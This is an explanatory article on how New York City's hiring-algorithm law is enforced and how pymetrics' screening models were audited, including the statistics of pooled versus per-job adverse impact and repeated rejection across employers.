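The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints. When the state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was sent back to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

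Complaints would be a weak basis for enforcement even with a better hotline. Rejected candidates rarely know whether a tool or a person made the decision, and they cannot tell whether the auditor used the right data.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had mostly not used its own formal procedure or asked the city's technology office for help.

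The review took its 32 companies from lists published by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, who had looked for employers with audits on their websites. It therefore could not detect the most basic violation, in which an employer is subject to the law but has posted nothing.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve how it handles complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state auditors had found. The department argued that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is unconvincing, because the department would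 have little evidence of violations if it did not look for them.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers on the law. Both firms gain business if employers expect tougher enforcement, but their accounts of the Comptroller's main findings agree.

The department changed direction in 2026 under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division, and predicts that it will scrutinise algorithmic decisions more aggressively. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. This makes cases under Local Law 144 more likely, but these changes don't show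 that the department has fined anyone under the law or begun the proactive checks it declined to make a year earlier.

Because the Comptroller's staff could interview officials and inspect the department's records, they answered a question that researchers outside government could not. But they audited the regulator and did not test whether any hiring tool was biased.

### Three audits of pymetrics

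Auditors need a vendor's records to learn how its tool treats real candidates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used records provided by pymetrics for the first large independent study of a hiring algorithm in use. Two earlier audits had reached reassuring conclusions.

Candidates for a job screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and normally recommends those above 0.5, and employers typically reject the rest.

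| Audit | Who carried it out | What it examined | Question it answered | Question it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Academics funded by pymetrics, with company staff | Seven models | Did the company constrain the models to avoid adverse impact during training? | How did the models treat real applicants? |
| 2023 | pymetrics researchers | All applications together | Did the models as a whole recommend each group at similar rates? | Did they do so for each job? |
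| 2026 | Outside researchers with the company's data | Each job separately | How often did a job show adverse impact? | Why did it, and did the models choose good employees? |

The 2021 audit was by Christo Wilson and seven co-authors, at least two of whom also worked on the company's own analysis two years later. The audit's finding about training may still be correct. A model can treat groups similarly in the data its developer checks it on and still disadvantage one of them in use, because applicants for a particular job may differ from the people in that data.

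In the 2023 analysis, company researchers reported no racial differences that would prompt scrutiny under the US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white candidates, 56.8% from Hispanic candidates, 53.3% from Asian candidates and 52.5% from Black candidates. The impact ratio for Black candidates was 0.525 / 0.583, or 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold.

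### How pooling can hide a disparity

A ratio pooled across jobs can be close to 1 even if a tool strongly favours one group of applicants for some jobs.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Y's rate / X's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.50 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 (55%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.95 |

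In job A, applicants from group Y are half as likely to succeed as those from group X. This gap doesn't show in the pooled figure because three-quarters of group Y applied for job B, where they did better than group X. Those better results don't help group Y's applicants for job A.

Pooling can also create a disparity that does not exist in any job. Suppose one job selects 80% of applicants from every group and another selects 20%. If 80 of 100 people from group X apply for the first job and the other 20 for the second, while group Y does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 68% for X and 32% for Y. The ratio is 0.47, although each job selects both groups at the same rate. An employer therefore has its own reasons to want separate figures for each job.

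Bommasani and colleagues argue that the federal guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job, since their purpose was to identify discrimination by individual employers. New York City's guidance for Local Law 144 does not specify whether to analyze jobs separately, and its worked example appears to combine data from different jobs and even different employers. An auditor of the two-job tool above could follow that example and publish the 0.95 without calculating the 0.50.

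### The results for each position

The 2026 study covered 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each position with enough data, Bommasani and colleagues identified adverse impact against a group only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates was statistically significant.

For the second test, they divided the difference between the two groups' rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

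*z* = (difference in rates) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p* is the selection rate for both groups together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. A *z* of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In job A, *p* is 0.45 and the difference is 0.30, so *z* is about 4.3. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation. If the job had only ten applicants from each group and selected six and three, the impact ratio would still be 0.50, but *z* would be about 1.3, which is not significant.

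The researchers ran hundreds of tests, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit false alarms. It ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and lowers the 5% limit for each according to its rank. With 772 tests, for example, the limit for the tenth result is 5% × 10/772, or about 0.06%. The last result within its limit counts as significant, along with all those ranked before it. The correction aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results.

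| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 10.6% for Black applicants is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have received a recommendation.

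Missing data also limit this study, since about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem, partly because the study excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. That is plausible for the number of affected positions, but the ratio for a given position could be wrong in either direction if people who withheld their race did better or worse than others in the same group.

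The researchers reasonably used the American standard to measure disparity, but their results are also not a count of possible violations of US law, because US employment law would not cover many of the jobs. The applicants came from many countries, and the most common city in the data was London.

### The terms of access

Bommasani and colleagues signed an agreement that let them use pymetrics' data until the end of 2025. The company had 30 days to review each publication and could require them to delete its confidential information, but it could not veto or change their findings. It could delay publication for another 30 days to file a patent application. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the publication describe its efforts.

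These are good terms for an outside auditor, and the researchers published the agreement so that readers could judge them. But the researchers may not share the data, so nobody else can repeat the analysis without the company's permission. Either side could also end the agreement with 30 days' notice, which would have let the company stop the work if it disliked the direction.

The data came from the vendor, so they show whom the models recommended but not whom employers hired. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. They did not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not tell whether it could have built a less discriminatory one that served the same purpose. A court would want to know about both job performance and less discriminatory alternatives before deciding that an employer had broken the law.

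### Rejection by several employers at once

Bommasani and colleagues also used the vendor's records to examine what happens when many employers rely on the same vendor. An audit of a single employer cannot show this because it does not track candidates' applications to other employers.

Of the people who applied for four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, about 3% (0.418⁴) of these applicants would have been rejected every time. A more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate also showed more repeated rejection than chance would explain.

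One likely reason is that pymetrics stored candidates' game results and reused them for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application a candidate made in that time. Some employers also shared a model, so rejection by one guaranteed rejection by the other.

For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. This makes it more credible that sharing a vendor caused the difference between the two datasets, but does not prove it, because they also differ in many other ways, including the countries and types of job.

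To see whether rejected candidates could have succeeded elsewhere, pymetrics ran a sample of applicants through 495 of its models at the researchers' request. This produced usable results for 939 people, and at least 52 models recommended each of them, but a candidate might have to apply for many jobs before finding a model that recommended them. In a simulation in which people applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

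Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. The worry seems justified, since their study criticized pymetrics, which cooperated, and not the competitors that kept their records private. The researchers suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access to hiring algorithms, much as the Digital Services Act does for large platforms. Without such a right, the public will mostly learn about vendors willing to be examined.
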